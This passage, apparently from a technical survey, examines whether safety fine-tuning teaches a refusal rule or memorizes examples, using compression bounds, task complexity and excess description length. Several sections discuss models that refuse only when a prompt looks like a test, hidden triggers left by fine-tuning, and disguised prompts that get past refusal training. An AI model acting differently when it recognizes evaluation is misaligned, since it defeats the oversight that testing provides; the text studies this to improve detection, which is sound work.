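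Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, got much tighter bounds by counting tokens instead of documents. This raised *n* to 1.2 trillion on the Amber dataset, large enough to give a useful bound for models in practical use, despite their long descriptions. For LLaMA2 models rounded to 2 bits per weight, the bound on how often the model's first choice of token is wrong was 47.50% with 7 billion weights and 58.26% with 70 billion. The larger model predicts text better, but its description is ten times as long. Under the formula, the description adds about 20 percentage points to the larger model's bound and 6 to the smaller model's.

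The tighter bound guarantees less. It applies only to contexts in the training text, not to new ones, with the next token redrawn for each. For refusals, the equivalent would be a guarantee about the training prompts with their labels redrawn. A lookup table would easily satisfy it, since each prompt would get the same label as before.

Lotfi and colleagues reply that text can usually continue in many ways, so predicting a new continuation does require generalization. They also estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models and found that it correlated at 0.979 with accuracy on other tasks, though across only four model sizes. Their reply is reasonable for ordinary text but does not apply to refusals, where the prompt determines the label.

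Larger models do not necessarily have looser bounds on the gap between training and test loss. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* studies models trained on about 20 tokens per weight. As these models grow, their loss varies less from token to token and the information stored per weight appears to fall, so the bound shrinks.

The results closest to safety training come from Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues' experiments on fine-tuning, in which they encoded only the update. One task, QQP, was to decide whether two questions mean the same, and the other, CoLA, whether a sentence is grammatical:

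| Starting point | Error bound, QQP | Error bound, CoLA |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained GPT-2 | 35.27% | 38.89% |
| Random weights | 71.72% | 53.42% |

Pretraining makes a short and accurate update possible. The paper compares these bounds with the 50% error of random guessing, but that baseline is too easy to beat because the labels are unbalanced. Always giving the more common answer would be wrong on roughly 37% of QQP and 30% of CoLA. The QQP bound is barely better than that and the CoLA bound is worse, so neither guarantees that the model learned much about its task.

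### Complexity during grokking

Song and Ye's larger models showed grokking, in which a network answers every training example correctly long before its accuracy on new examples rises sharply, often to nearly 100%. Training accuracy is perfect before and after this rise, so researchers can check whether the network's compressed size differs between the two stages.

DeMoss and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 113, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 112. Each operation has 12,769 possible problems. The networks trained on 20% of them for addition and multiplication and 30% for subtraction and division, with six random seeds.

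When networks were trained with regularization, which discourages complicated weights, their compressed size rose as they memorized and fell as they generalized. Some used weight decay alone, while others added noise to the weights and a penalty on high rank. Networks trained without regularization memorized their training problems and never generalized, and their compressed size stayed large.

The evidence is the rise and fall in compressed size, because the sizes never became small. A table of answers to the 2,554 addition problems in the training set takes about 17,400 bits. The description would have to take fewer than about 7,400 bits for the Occam bound to add less than 1 to the error, and none of the networks gave a useful bound. An auditor who saw one finished network and its compressed size could not have concluded that it had learned to add.

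It is also unclear whether simplification causes generalization. Regularization pushes the weights towards compressible settings whatever the network is learning. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) finds that several measures of complexity fall together as networks generalize in modular arithmetic, but it presents the link as a hypothesis about transformers, not a proof about how training works.

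The finding also holds when complexity is measured without file sizes. In *Grokking as Compression*, Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023) measured complexity by counting the different linear mappings that a network applies to its inputs. Once compression began, the test loss was linearly related to this number but had a more complicated relationship with the overall size of the weights.

### Training for a short description

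If a rule is shorter than a lookup table, training that directly minimizes description length should favor the rule. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) tested this on very small recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time. The networks predicted the next symbol in six artificial languages. One, Dyck-2, consists of correctly nested brackets of two kinds, and another is a toy version of English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep".

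For each language, the researchers put a network that made perfect predictions into a population of random networks. They then ran a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters networks at random and keeps the better ones. They scored each network by its loss on the training strings plus a penalty, with lower scores being better. One penalty was the number of bits needed to describe the network. Two standard ones, L1 and L2, add up the absolute values and the squared values of the weights, respectively.

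The test gap in the following table is the percentage by which the cost of the test strings exceeded the lowest achievable cost:

| Penalty | Dyck-2, network bits | Dyck-2, test gap | Toy English, network bits | Toy English, test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Perfect network at the start) | 579 | 0% | 870 | 0% |
| Description length | 327 | 2.0% | 414 | 2.0% |
| L1 | 1,629 | 16.1% | 1,215 | 12.6% |
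| L2 | 2,248 | 21.3% | 1,330 | 21.0% |
| None, with a cap on size | 1,757 | 12.5% | 2,625 | 39.4% |

With the description-length penalty, the search kept the perfect network or found a shorter one that was nearly as good. The other searches replaced the perfect network with larger ones that fitted the training strings better than the true probabilities do, which means these networks had learned chance patterns in the sample.

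L1 and L2 don't prevent this because a small weight can still hold a lot of information in its digits. Abudy and colleagues write each weight as a fraction. The weight 0.1 is 1/10, which takes few bits, while the smaller weight 0.02234 is 1,117/50,000, which takes more. In principle, a network could store its whole training set in the digits of one tiny weight. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) had already found in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* that, for one simple language, the correct network was an optimum under description length but not under L1, L2 or other common remedies for overfitting.

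These experiments show that the objective favours the rule when the search starts from it. Finding the rule from scratch is harder, because gradient descent cannot minimize a count of bits. Each genetic search used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours to produce networks of a few hundred bits. This method cannot yet be used for the safety training of a large language model.

### Compressibility and tolerance to error in the weights

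Singular learning theory explains how a network with many weights can have a short description. It covers models in which many different settings of the weights give the same predictions. If one in a billion of the possible settings performs within the tolerance, it takes about 30 bits to specify one that does, however many weights there are. The learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly this share shrinks as the tolerance tightens. For a small tolerance ε, the share is roughly proportional to ε^λ.

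In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) prove that a two-part code exists whose length, beyond the bits needed for unavoidable noise, grows as λ log *n*. The classical formula uses half the number of weights in place of λ, and λ can be much smaller than that for neural networks.

They tested the connection on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, saved at different stages of training. For each saved model, they found the smallest number of rounding levels that raised the loss by no more than 0.5, and separately estimated λ near the trained weights. Over long stretches of training, the relationship between the two was close to linear, with an R² of 0.98 or more. Both quantities also rise steadily during training, so some of the agreement may reflect only that shared trend. The estimates of λ also depend on the estimator's settings, and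 nobody knows the true values for models of this size.

### Separating memorized from shared components

If a network has both learned a rule and memorized examples, a single figure for its size doesn't distinguish the two. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) separates them by curvature, a measure of how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction.

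The loss on one memorized example is very sensitive to changes to the weights in a few directions. These directions differ between examples, so the loss averaged over many examples is almost flat along them, but it stays curved along directions that many examples share. Merullo and colleagues therefore estimate the average curvature from a sample of text, split the weights into components, and delete the flattest ones. This doesn't require a list of memorized passages, although they used one to choose which layers to edit.

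They first tested the edit on an image classifier that had memorized known examples. They had trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with random labels on 10% of the training images. Before the edit, the network gave the memorized wrong label for 81.6% of those images and the true label for 10.5%. Afterwards, it gave the memorized label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%, and its accuracy on new images had risen from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network had learned a rule that applied to most of the mislabelled images, but the memorized labels had been overriding it.

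In OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights, the edit cut the share of memorized passages that the model recited exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%. Other abilities survived to different degrees:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
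| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Arithmetic follows rules, yet the edit damaged it more than recall of facts. On one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues cannot say whether the model had memorized sums or used a precise mechanism that few other tasks share. If refusals disappeared after such an edit, it would be similarly unclear whether the model had memorized them or used a specialized mechanism. Refusals that survived would be better evidence of a learned rule, because they would have to depend on components that much other behaviour also uses.

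### What a failure to compress means

A short description limits how much a network can have memorized. At most 2^200 updates have 200-bit descriptions, so the probability that any of them reproduces 10,000 coin-flip labels is at most 2^(−9,800). Some memorization is still possible. Identifying one prompt out of 10,000 takes about 13 bits, so a 2,000-bit update could hold the 120-bit refusal rule and about 140 memorized exceptions.

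Failing to find a short description is much weaker evidence than finding one, because the compressor may have missed it. When DeMoss and colleagues ran bzip2 directly on the weights, the file size hardly changed during training. Rounding without low-rank factors gave sizes about twice as large as the full method, and it did not show the fall in complexity in the addition and subtraction networks trained with weight decay alone. A researcher with only these tools would have concluded that those networks still stored a lookup table after they had learned the rule.

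In a more extreme case, Abudy and colleagues took a perfect network for strings of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s, and trained it further by gradient descent without a penalty. Its description grew from 274 bits to 5,524, while its test loss rose by about 0.1%. Their encoding uses bits for every digit of a weight, and gradient descent had presumably added digits that made almost no difference to the predictions.

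A long description can also reflect real learning. The Pythia models became harder to compress during training, even as they got better at predicting text. Similarly, an update might have a long description because safety training taught the model many distinctions between harmful and harmless requests, rather than because the model stored the prompts.

Comparing sizes under the same compressor is more informative than measuring a single size. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on number sequences produced by short formulas, and others on random sequences of the same numbers. As the researchers rounded the weights more coarsely, the models lost the ability to recall the random sequences far sooner than the regular ones. A developer could make a similar comparison by training a second copy of the original model in the same way on the same prompts, but with coin-flip labels. If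 the real update compresses to 3,000 bits and the coin-flip update only to 12,000, the real labels took far fewer bits to store. If neither compresses below 50,000 bits, the compressor is too weak to distinguish a rule from a lookup table.

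## Small updates to a pretrained model and the rules they select

A short weight update limits how much a model can have memorized, but for a pretrained model it is weak evidence of which rule the model learned. A model learns from its pretraining text to imitate many general ways of responding to requests, from cautious to reckless. Fine-tuning may therefore only have to select one of them. If so, the update can be tiny whichever one it selects.

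Suppose the original model can carry out *m* policies, all equally likely. The sender and receiver both have this model, so they can number the policies in advance. The sender then transmits the number of the chosen policy, which takes log₂ *m* bits. Choosing among 1,024 policies takes 10 bits, and choosing among a million takes about 20. If the policies are not equally likely, a policy with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits.

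The number of bits needed to select a policy depends on how probable the policy was beforehand, not on whether the developer wanted it. If "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse anything that mentions killing" are both among 1,024 equally probable policies, each takes 10 bits to select.

### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how many bits it takes to adapt a pretrained model to a task. The hypothesis in the title dates from 2023. It holds that a language model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style of response to use. To make this precise, they define the complexity of a task *T* at a score δ as

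C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program whose average score on T is at least δ.

The conditional version, C(T, δ | θ), lets the program use a model with weights θ. The hypothesis is then that many tasks have high complexity on their own but low complexity given a pretrained model.

As with Kolmogorov complexity, the researchers could only search for short programs and take the best ones as upper bounds. They built programs in three ways:

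- Send examples. The program contains compressed training examples, decompresses them with the model's help, and fine-tunes the model on them.
- Send weights. The program contains a trained adapter and attaches it to the model.
- Send a prompt. The program contains compressed instructions or worked examples and puts them in front of every input.

The bit count included the Python script and the data it loads, but not the model or standard software libraries. The models were SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, and two sizes of Olmo3, with 7 and 32 billion. The tasks were school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection, English-to-French translation, and following instructions.

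Before adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits raised the largest model to 72.2%, and one of about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) raised it to 78.4%. In translation, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. The script takes up 2,832 to 3,704 bits of such a program, so the mathematics program had room for at most about 1,500 bits of examples or instructions. In instruction following, the models reached their best scores only with programs of slightly over 10 million bits.

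Prompts gave the shortest programs, compressed training examples gave longer ones, and adapters gave the longest. A program made of compressed examples is a list of training cases, so a short program need not contain anything like a written rule. Such a list can also be far shorter than the weight update it produces. One earlier method compresses a fine-tuning update to about 1 bit per weight, which is 3 billion bits for SmolLM3, but the researchers' largest dataset takes only about 30 million bits. A developer who wants a short description of a safety update should therefore also calculate how many bits it takes to encode the training data with the original model, because anyone with the data and the training procedure can reproduce the update.

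The researchers repeated the measurement after post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. To reach its best scores, the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 needed a program of about 5 million bits for mathematics and 25 million for following instructions. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) hardly helped, though the paper's conclusion gives the figure as less than one kilobyte. The post-training data included the training data for both tasks, which may explain part of the drop in program length.

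Similarly, a model that has finished safety training refuses by default, so getting it to refuse takes almost no extra bits, however it learned to. To measure what safety training added, the developer has to start from the model from before that training.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not study refusals, which might take more or fewer bits than the tasks they tested. Although 1.2 million bits is short compared with the model, it is enough to store more than a million refusal labels at one bit each. By the Occam bound, a developer would need about 6.7 million independent examples to bring the added error below 0.25 at that length, compared with about 24,000 for a 4,358-bit program.

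### Updates of a few hundred bits

Reinforcement learning can produce much smaller updates. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only a few numbers, each of which moves many weights along a fixed random direction. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K and rewarded it for correct answers. With 13 trained numbers of 16 bits each, or 208 bits, its accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. With 120 numbers, it reached 95%. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions reached only 83% and 84% with updates of the same sizes.

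They suggest that supervised training has to fit every word of the given solutions, including wording unrelated to the mathematics. A reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most one bit per attempt, all of it about success at the task. If this is correct, safety training by reinforcement learning could change a model's behaviour with an update far shorter than a list of its training prompts.

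An update of 208 bits is much too short to store the answers to the 7,500 training problems, and the Occam bound would add only about 0.10 to the training error. This is good evidence that the model was using a general ability. However, the bound assumes that the original model had not already trained on these problems, and Morris and colleagues mention signs that Qwen models may have seen similar ones. Another table in their paper, using a figure from an earlier study, gives the model's accuracy before the update as 88.2% instead of 76%, so some of the improvement may come from the format of the answers or the way the researchers prompted the model.

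Even random changes to the weights can select useful behaviour. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made up to 5,000 copies of a pretrained model, added different random noise to each copy's weights, scored the copies on a small training set and kept the best. The receiver can regenerate the noise from its seed, so identifying one copy out of 5,000 takes 12.3 bits. Their full method chooses each answer by a vote among the best 50 copies, and identifying those takes about 400 bits. On models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, this method mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods given the same training computation. Part of the gain came from better formatting.

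Random changes improved performance more often in larger models. A pretrained model therefore seems to have many specialized variants close by, and an experiment with simple curves suggests that varied pretraining produces them. The researchers pretrained one small network on several kinds of curve and another only on straight lines, and left a third untrained. They then made 1,000 noisy copies of each and tested how the copies continued a straight line. Copies of the first network continued it in many different ways, some accurate. Noise barely changed the untrained network's predictions, and the network pretrained on lines was already nearly perfect.

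The noise that most improved a copy on one task tended to make it worse on others. This matters for safety because the method selects a copy only by its score. If two copies refuse the same prompts in the scoring set, the method does not favour the one that would also refuse prompts outside that set.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 conference paper, reports figures that follow the same pattern for ordinary fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the performance difference between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of weights. At 16 bits each, 100 weights take 1,600 bits and 10,000 take 160,000, so recovering 95% of the difference needs a far longer description than recovering half.

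### How far one label narrows the choice

A training label helps select a policy only if the candidate policies disagree about it. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely policies, and half of them refuse a certain prompt. The label for that prompt takes one bit to encode and rules out half the policies, so ten labels that each halve the remaining policies can identify a single one. If all the remaining policies agree on a prompt, its label takes no bits and rules out nothing.

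The mutual information between a label and a policy can never exceed the label's entropy, which is at most one bit for "refuse" or "comply". Donoway and colleagues argue that a single label can carry much more information about the right policy than its entropy, as much as log₂ *m* bits even when the entropy is small, but this is false as a statement about averages.

A particular label can narrow the candidates to a single policy. If only one policy in 1,024 complies with a prompt, the label "comply" carries 10 bits and leaves only that policy. But "comply" has a probability of 1/1,024, and the label "refuse" would rule out only one policy, so the label carries about 0.011 bits on average. The paper's formal proposition does not cover this case, because it assumes that exactly one policy predicts the observed label and that every possible label is predicted by the same number of policies.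 The number of policies must then equal the number of labels, so with two labels there are only two policies.

The practical conclusion still holds, because a developer who knows the intended policy doesn't have to pick prompts at random. They can look for a prompt that most of the other candidates would answer incorrectly, and a single label for that prompt may provide many bits of information.

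### Elicited and taught abilities

The selection argument applies only if the model already has the behaviour. Researchers say that fine-tuning elicits an ability the model already had and teaches one it lacked. A model may fail a task before fine-tuning in either case, so the two can look alike from outside. Donoway and colleagues propose distinguishing them by excess description length (EDL), the information from the training labels that helps the model predict new cases.

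If fine-tuning elicits an ability, the first few examples supply most of the information, and EDL per example falls steadily as the dataset grows. If it teaches one, EDL per example can rise at first. The researchers explain the rise with a simple model in which a task consists of *K* separate concepts. Once the learner has seen one example of a concept, it saves Δ bits on every later case of it. With *n* random examples,

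EDL per example = (KΔ/n) × [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)].

With few examples, the trained model still fails on most new cases, so little of what it trained on helps. EDL per example peaks when *n* is about 1.79 *K*, and falls once further examples mostly repeat known concepts. The following table takes 100 concepts worth 1 bit each. For comparison, it assumes that elicitation needs 10 bits in total and gets them from the first few examples:

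| Training examples | EDL per example, taught | EDL per example, elicited |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 179 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Donoway and colleagues report both the taught and the elicited pattern in experiments with Llama, Qwen and TinyStories models on arithmetic and reasoning. When they first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, the target task changed from the taught pattern to the elicited one and needed 10 to 100 times less information. This is better evidence than the curves alone, because the pattern changed when the researchers changed what the model already knew.

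*Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper on the same measure, extends the finding to reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. In some cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large part of its best performance.

The two kinds of learning also differ in how large an adapter they need. Adapters begin to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trainable weight when the ability is elicited, and at about 1 bit or more when it is taught. Donoway and colleagues describe these thresholds as limits on how much the adapter can hold, but say the theory behind them is an open question.

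Storage can plausibly explain only taught abilities. Tan and colleagues found that the smallest standard adapters on Qwen2.5 models could memorize 2.0 to 2.5 bits per weight, so an adapter with 0.05 bits of EDL per weight contains far less useful information than it could hold. It may also be storing irrelevant details of the training answers, which EDL does not count.

Learning the answer format can distort the curve. A model picks up a fixed format in a few examples, so EDL per example drops early even if the task itself has to be taught. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. For safety training, that means scoring the decision to refuse, not the wording of the apology.

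A developer could use these patterns to find out whether safety training brought out an existing way of refusing or built a new one. If the curve falls from the start, the original model probably already had the policy that training selected. That policy could be the intended rule, but it could equally be a keyword shortcut. The training's effect may also be easy to reverse, since a second small update could select a different policy.

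### A policy that refuses only in tests

The policies "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests when this looks like a test" give the same labels on the training data if every training prompt looks like a test. Both also generalize to new prompts that look like tests, and both could come from a small update. A developer could therefore measure a short description and a low test loss under either policy.

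One reason for optimism is that the second policy contains an extra condition, "when this looks like a test". The condition takes 60 bits in the earlier vocabulary of 1,024 words, so a preference for short descriptions favours the policy without it. But it may take far fewer bits in a model that already represents the difference between tests and ordinary use. It can also save more bits on the training data than it adds to the policy. Suppose the data include some casual conversations in which the assistant goes along with a mildly harmful request. If each takes 5.64 bits to encode under the simple policy and almost none under the conditional one, eleven of them are enough to give the conditional policy the shorter total, even with the 60-bit condition.

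A test set drawn at random might contain some disputed prompts, but averaging the loss over the whole set would hide their effect. Donoway and colleagues show that a rule that saves Δ bits on a share π of inputs improves the average loss by only πΔ bits. If the two policies differ on 0.1% of inputs, by 5 bits each, their average losses differ by 0.005 bits.

With 1,000 test prompts, the expected difference is 5 bits in total, and the sample has a 37% chance of containing no disputed prompt. The standard error of the average difference per prompt is about 0.005 bits, as large as the average itself. In a million real requests, however, the policies would disagree about 1,000 times.

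The share also depends on which set of requests the developer counts. Harmful requests that don't look like tests may be missing from a safety benchmark but still make up most of the harmful requests from real users.

Task complexity has the same limitation, because it averages a program's score over inputs. If the required score is 99%, a program that fails on 0.1% of inputs can meet it, and so can one that never fails.

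### Behaviour that depends on context after fine-tuning

Fine-tuned models sometimes learn conditional policies of this kind. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied ways to prevent emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow harmful training data to unrelated areas. One method is to mix the harmful data with harmless data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for safe dishes without fish.

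The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?". When the researchers asked how to do so in the maritime industry, 4.3% of its answers were misaligned. Its answers to a remark about feeling bored on a fishing trip were misaligned 8.7% of the time, but none were misaligned when the same remark was about a road trip.

They found larger effects with computer code. They trained models on a mixture of insecure code and harmless chat, then asked them questions unrelated to programming. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned. The share rose to 22.3% when an added instruction told the model to format its answer as a Python string. A failure rate of 22.3% adds about 0.36 bits to the loss on a prompt. If one test prompt in a thousand had this format, the average loss would rise by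 less than 0.0004 bits.

In the experiment closest to safety training, the researchers trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. GPT-4o then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the formatting instruction, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it, while the original model gave none. The rate was still low, and most of the failures came from two of the eight questions, but a developer who tested only with the standard questions would have concluded that the problem was gone.

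Dubiński and colleagues add that MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar dependence on context in 2025, in a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

These results fit the arithmetic of conditional policies. The harmless data contradict the policy "behave badly everywhere", but adding a short condition, such as "in contexts like the code examples", makes it fit both parts of the training set. The researchers acknowledge that the experiments are small and artificial, and the remedies often reduced bad behaviour even when the trigger was present. The experiments show that further training can leave a conditional policy in place, but their triggers came from unusual training data and were unrelated to detecting tests.

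Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that a prompt belongs to an evaluation. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that earlier studies found that simple probes can separate test-like from ordinary contexts in a model's internal representations. The update would therefore not have to teach the model this distinction, which makes a short condition based on it plausible.

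The same paper cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested in their written reasoning also refused more often and got higher safety scores. That correlation could arise simply because openly harmful prompts look more like tests. Steering experiments avoid this problem by directly changing the model's internal representation of evaluation. These changes affected how models behaved, including how often they complied with harmful requests.

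*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned. The model had remarked on the evaluation so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

But "looks like a test" may not be a single condition. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several ways of measuring awareness in open models and found at least three weakly related traits. Only one of fifteen correlations between the measurements was statistically significant. A policy of refusing in anything that resembles a test might therefore need a longer description than its wording suggests, and a small update would then be less likely to produce it. A policy that depends on just one of these traits could still have a short description.

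None of this research shows that safety training has taught a model to refuse only in tests. A model may follow the intended rule most of the time and just be more cautious when it recognizes an evaluation. The codelength of its refusals on a benchmark would not distinguish it from a model that refuses only when it recognizes one.

### Giving rare inputs more weight

The developer can reply that nobody has to test on a random sample. If the two policies differ by 5 bits on each disputed prompt, a set of 100 prompts that includes 50 disputed ones raises the average difference from 0.005 bits to 2.5, and the total to 250 bits. Dubiński and colleagues did this by adding a maritime setting or a formatting instruction to their questions. These small changes revealed behaviour that did not appear at all with the original questions.

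The developer should also calculate loss and EDL separately for each group of prompts. Donoway and colleagues note that a low EDL over the whole distribution doesn't rule out a large change on part of it. A group containing only disputed prompts shows the full 5-bit difference.

Disputed prompts are useful in training too. If an ideal learner starts out considering both policies equally likely, one label with a 5-bit difference shifts the odds to 32 to 1, and two such labels shift them to 1,024 to 1. A neural network might memorize two disputed prompts as exceptions instead, so in practice the developer needs a larger and more varied set.

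As with shortcuts, the developer has to think of the condition first, and some triggers are hard to guess. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that can make it adopt the persona of Hitler. To contain the effect, they included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" in every training example. Most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without that instruction, but nearly always did with it. Some also did so when the instruction was "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which is worded similarly but means the opposite.

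Testing for evaluation awareness is even harder, because prompts written to look like ordinary use may still look like a test to the model. Requests from real conversations are less likely to have this problem. Another option is to steer the model's internal representations towards ordinary use and measure the refusal loss on the same harmful prompts with and without steering. As with erasure, the control is an equally large change in an unrelated direction.

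If the loss rises much more when the developer steers towards ordinary use than in the control, the refusals depended partly on signs of a test. If it doesn't rise, the developer may have steered the wrong trait. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that the effect on a model's behaviour varies with how the model frames a prompt as a test, and recommends analysing each framing separately. A developer who only suppresses remarks about tests in general could miss the one framing the refusals depend on.

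## Testing safety training: present evidence and a controlled experiment

Refusal training carries over to new prompts, but mostly to those that resemble the training prompts. Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Game*, measured how the effect fades with distance from the training prompts in three open chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned small adapters for about 34 passes over 47 harmful prompts, all disguised to get past a model's safety training. They then sampled ten replies to each of 2,999 other disguised prompts, and a larger language model judged which replies were refusals.

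### Refusals near and far from the training prompts

For each test prompt, they measured the distance to the nearest training prompt in the original model's internal representations. They then fitted a curve that is flat near the training prompts, slopes in between, and is flat again far away. The refusal rates were:

| Model | Average before | Average after | After, near training prompts | After, far from them |
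|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 29.9% | 80.8% | 100% | 22% |
| Mistral | 12.1% | 85.6% | 96% | 57% |
| Qwen | 28.5% | 73.6% | 87% | 26% |

The results look like what Chollet calls local generalization, competence near the trained cases that doesn't extend much further. Pure lookup can't explain the rise in the averages, because none of the test prompts were in the training set. Blanket refusal can't explain it either, because the models refused at most one in 30 harmless prompts. Their scores on a general knowledge test moved by no more than two points.

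The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. The table uses the distance measure that gave the strongest results. With distances based only on each prompt's last token, Llama's refusals fell from 89% to 49%, and Mistral's from 90% to 68%. The curves show the refusal rate after fine-tuning, not how much fine-tuning raised it. Llama refused only 22% of the most distant prompts, which is below its average before fine-tuning, so it may have refused those prompts less often than others even before fine-tuning. Each training setup used one random seed.

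In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of such failures. They fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests briefly and answer other requests helpfully. They used two datasets, one with 800 harmful requests and one with 5,000. The smaller one was enough to make the model refuse most plainly worded harmful requests, but the model often complied with disguised ones.

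They then sampled up to 128 replies to each disguised request and counted the model as safe if at least one reply was safe. By this standard, the success rate of the disguises fell by 60% on average. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge it needed, but that refusal training failed to make the model use it consistently.

That standard is very lenient. A model that refuses only 2% of the time has a 92% chance of refusing at least once in 128 independent attempts. Encoding "refuse" with this model takes 5.64 bits, compared with 1 bit for a coin flip, so the model does much worse than a coin flip by codelength. The sampling result shows that the model could still refuse, but not that it recognized the harm.

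Their two-dimensional plots of the model's internal representations are more direct evidence of a shortcut. Plainly harmful requests formed a separate group, while disguised ones overlapped with harmless requests, as we would expect if the model had learned to react to openly harmful wording. But a probe might still distinguish disguised harmful requests from harmless ones using dimensions the plots don't show.

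### The elasticity argument

Further fine-tuning can also undo refusals, sometimes even when the new data are harmless. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, explain this with a compression argument. They treat a language model as a program of limited size that compresses all its training data together. There is far more pretraining data than safety data, so the program saves more bits by fitting the pretraining data well.

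In their mathematical model, each dataset is a tree of possible responses written in 0s and 1s, with a probability for each branch. A language model reproduces the tree down to a depth that increases with the model's size, and uses the best code for those probabilities. When it compresses several datasets together, each branch gets the average of its probabilities in the individual datasets, weighted by dataset size.

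Ji and colleagues then add a small third dataset, which represents later fine-tuning. They derive that compression of the safety data changes about *k* times as fast as compression of the pretraining data, where

k = size of the pretraining data / size of the safety data.

If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger than the safety data, the model's compression of the safety data worsens 10,000 times as fast as its compression of the pretraining data. The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more under the same pull. They call the model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour "elasticity".

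The theorem assumes that response probabilities follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues name this assumption as their main theoretical limitation. A more serious problem is that the theorem describes a model that compresses all three datasets at once. In practice, fine-tuning comes last and usually doesn't include the earlier data, so the order of training matters too. The paper's definitions are also inconsistent. The paper subtracts the compression rate from a constant, so a larger result should mean better compression, but the text treats an increase as a loss.

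The experiments provide some support for elasticity but don't test this formula. In one, the researchers fine-tuned three Llama models and saved each at three stages. They then trained earlier versions on responses from later ones, and vice versa. In all 27 comparisons, the training loss was lower when the later version was trained on the earlier version's responses, though sometimes by very little (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). The two directions used different responses as targets, so the loss may have been lower because the earlier version's responses were easier to predict.

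A second experiment trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe responses and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe responses started out safer, but their safety fell faster at first and then levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) found that bad behaviour is just as easy to reverse. Models they had fine-tuned to misbehave returned to normal after a few steps of training on harmless data. The researchers also varied the safety data, from a single fixed template to a wide range of styles. Models trained on the narrower data lost their safe behaviour faster, even when the later data had nothing to do with safety.

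In a third stage, the researchers repeated the original training. Models that had received more of that training the first time relearned the behaviour faster, although the researchers had matched the models' scores at the start of the stage. Some trace of the first training must therefore have survived its reversal. Huang, Chen and Dong point out that elasticity alone doesn't explain this.

For a developer worried about memorization, the main problem with the elasticity argument is that it depends only on dataset size. A set of 10,000 refusals that follow the intended rule has the same *k* as a set of 10,000 coin-flip labels. The argument may help explain why safety training is fragile, but it can't help determine whether a model learned a rule or memorized its examples.

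### Refusals in compressed models

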